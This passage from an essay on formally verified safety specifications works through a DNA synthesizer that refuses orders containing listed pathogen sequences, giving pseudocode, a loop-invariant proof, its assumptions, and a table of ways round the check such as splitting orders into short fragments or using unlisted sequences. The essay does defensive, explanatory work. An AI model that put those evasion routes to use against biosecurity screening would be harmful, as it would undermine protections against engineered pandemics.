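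The usual reply to Dickson is that many useful properties can be specified without a model of the whole world. Specifying a dose limit for a drug pump requires no theory of medicine, though doctors have to choose the limit. A more ambitious example is a DNA synthesizer that won't make certain sequences, and it is relevant to one of the disasters people fear most.

### A DNA synthesizer that refuses listed sequences

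A DNA synthesizer makes DNA from a text written in four letters. Suppose experts have compiled a list of 50-letter sequences taken from dangerous viruses and bacteria. The specification is that the machine never makes an order containing a listed sequence on either of the two strands of the DNA. The program might be:

```
order(s):
    for each 50-letter stretch w of s:
        if w is on the list, on either strand:  refuse and stop
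    synthesize(s)
```

The proof uses the loop invariant that none of the stretches checked so far is on the list. This is trivially true at the start, and it stays true because the program stops as soon as it finds a match. The program therefore reaches the last line only if no stretch of the order is on the list.

An order of 3,000 letters has 2,951 stretches of 50 letters, and there are about 10^30 possible 50-letter sequences. That is far too many to test, but the theorem covers all of them. It also holds for any list, so experts can add sequences without a new proof. The theorem applies whoever places the order. Even a superintelligent program with a brilliant argument for an exception couldn't get one, because the program that checks orders has no way to grant exceptions.

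The proof does depend on several assumptions:

- the last line is the only way to make the machine produce DNA;
- the chemical equipment makes the sequence it receives;
- nobody can change the program, or change the list without permission;
- the trusted base is correct.

Engineers could prove part of the third assumption by having the program accept only lists with a valid digital signature. They could also put the electronics in a sealed case that erases its keys when someone opens it. As Dickson's objection implies, they would have to test whether the case detects every way of opening it, because that depends on physical materials.

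Some dangers remain even if every assumption holds:

| What someone might try | Whether the theorem rules it out |
|---|---|
| Ordering a listed sequence | Yes |
| Hiding a listed sequence inside a long, harmless order | Yes |
| Ordering a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list | No |
| Ordering fragments too short to match and joining them elsewhere | No |
| Using another machine that has no such check | No |

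A stricter specification could cover more of these cases. It could also reject sequences similar to listed ones, or compare the proteins they encode, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. The program could also record earlier orders and check fragments together. All these rules are still precise statements about text, so a verifier could handle them without a model of biology. Covering machines elsewhere would require laws and inspections as well as proofs.

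The list itself is harder to fix. It works best against people who want to copy a known pathogen. A superintelligent program might design a new one that resembles nothing on the list, and no biologist could write a formal rule that recognizes every sequence capable of causing a pandemic.

People could reverse the rule, so that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The machine would then refuse a dangerous sequence that the experts had overlooked, which the original rule could allow, but it would also refuse many harmless sequences that nobody had approved yet. The specification would still need no theory of disease, but researchers would have to wait for approval of each new sequence. People would also have to decide what to approve, and if the superintelligent program understood biology far better than they did, they might have little basis for deciding except its advice.
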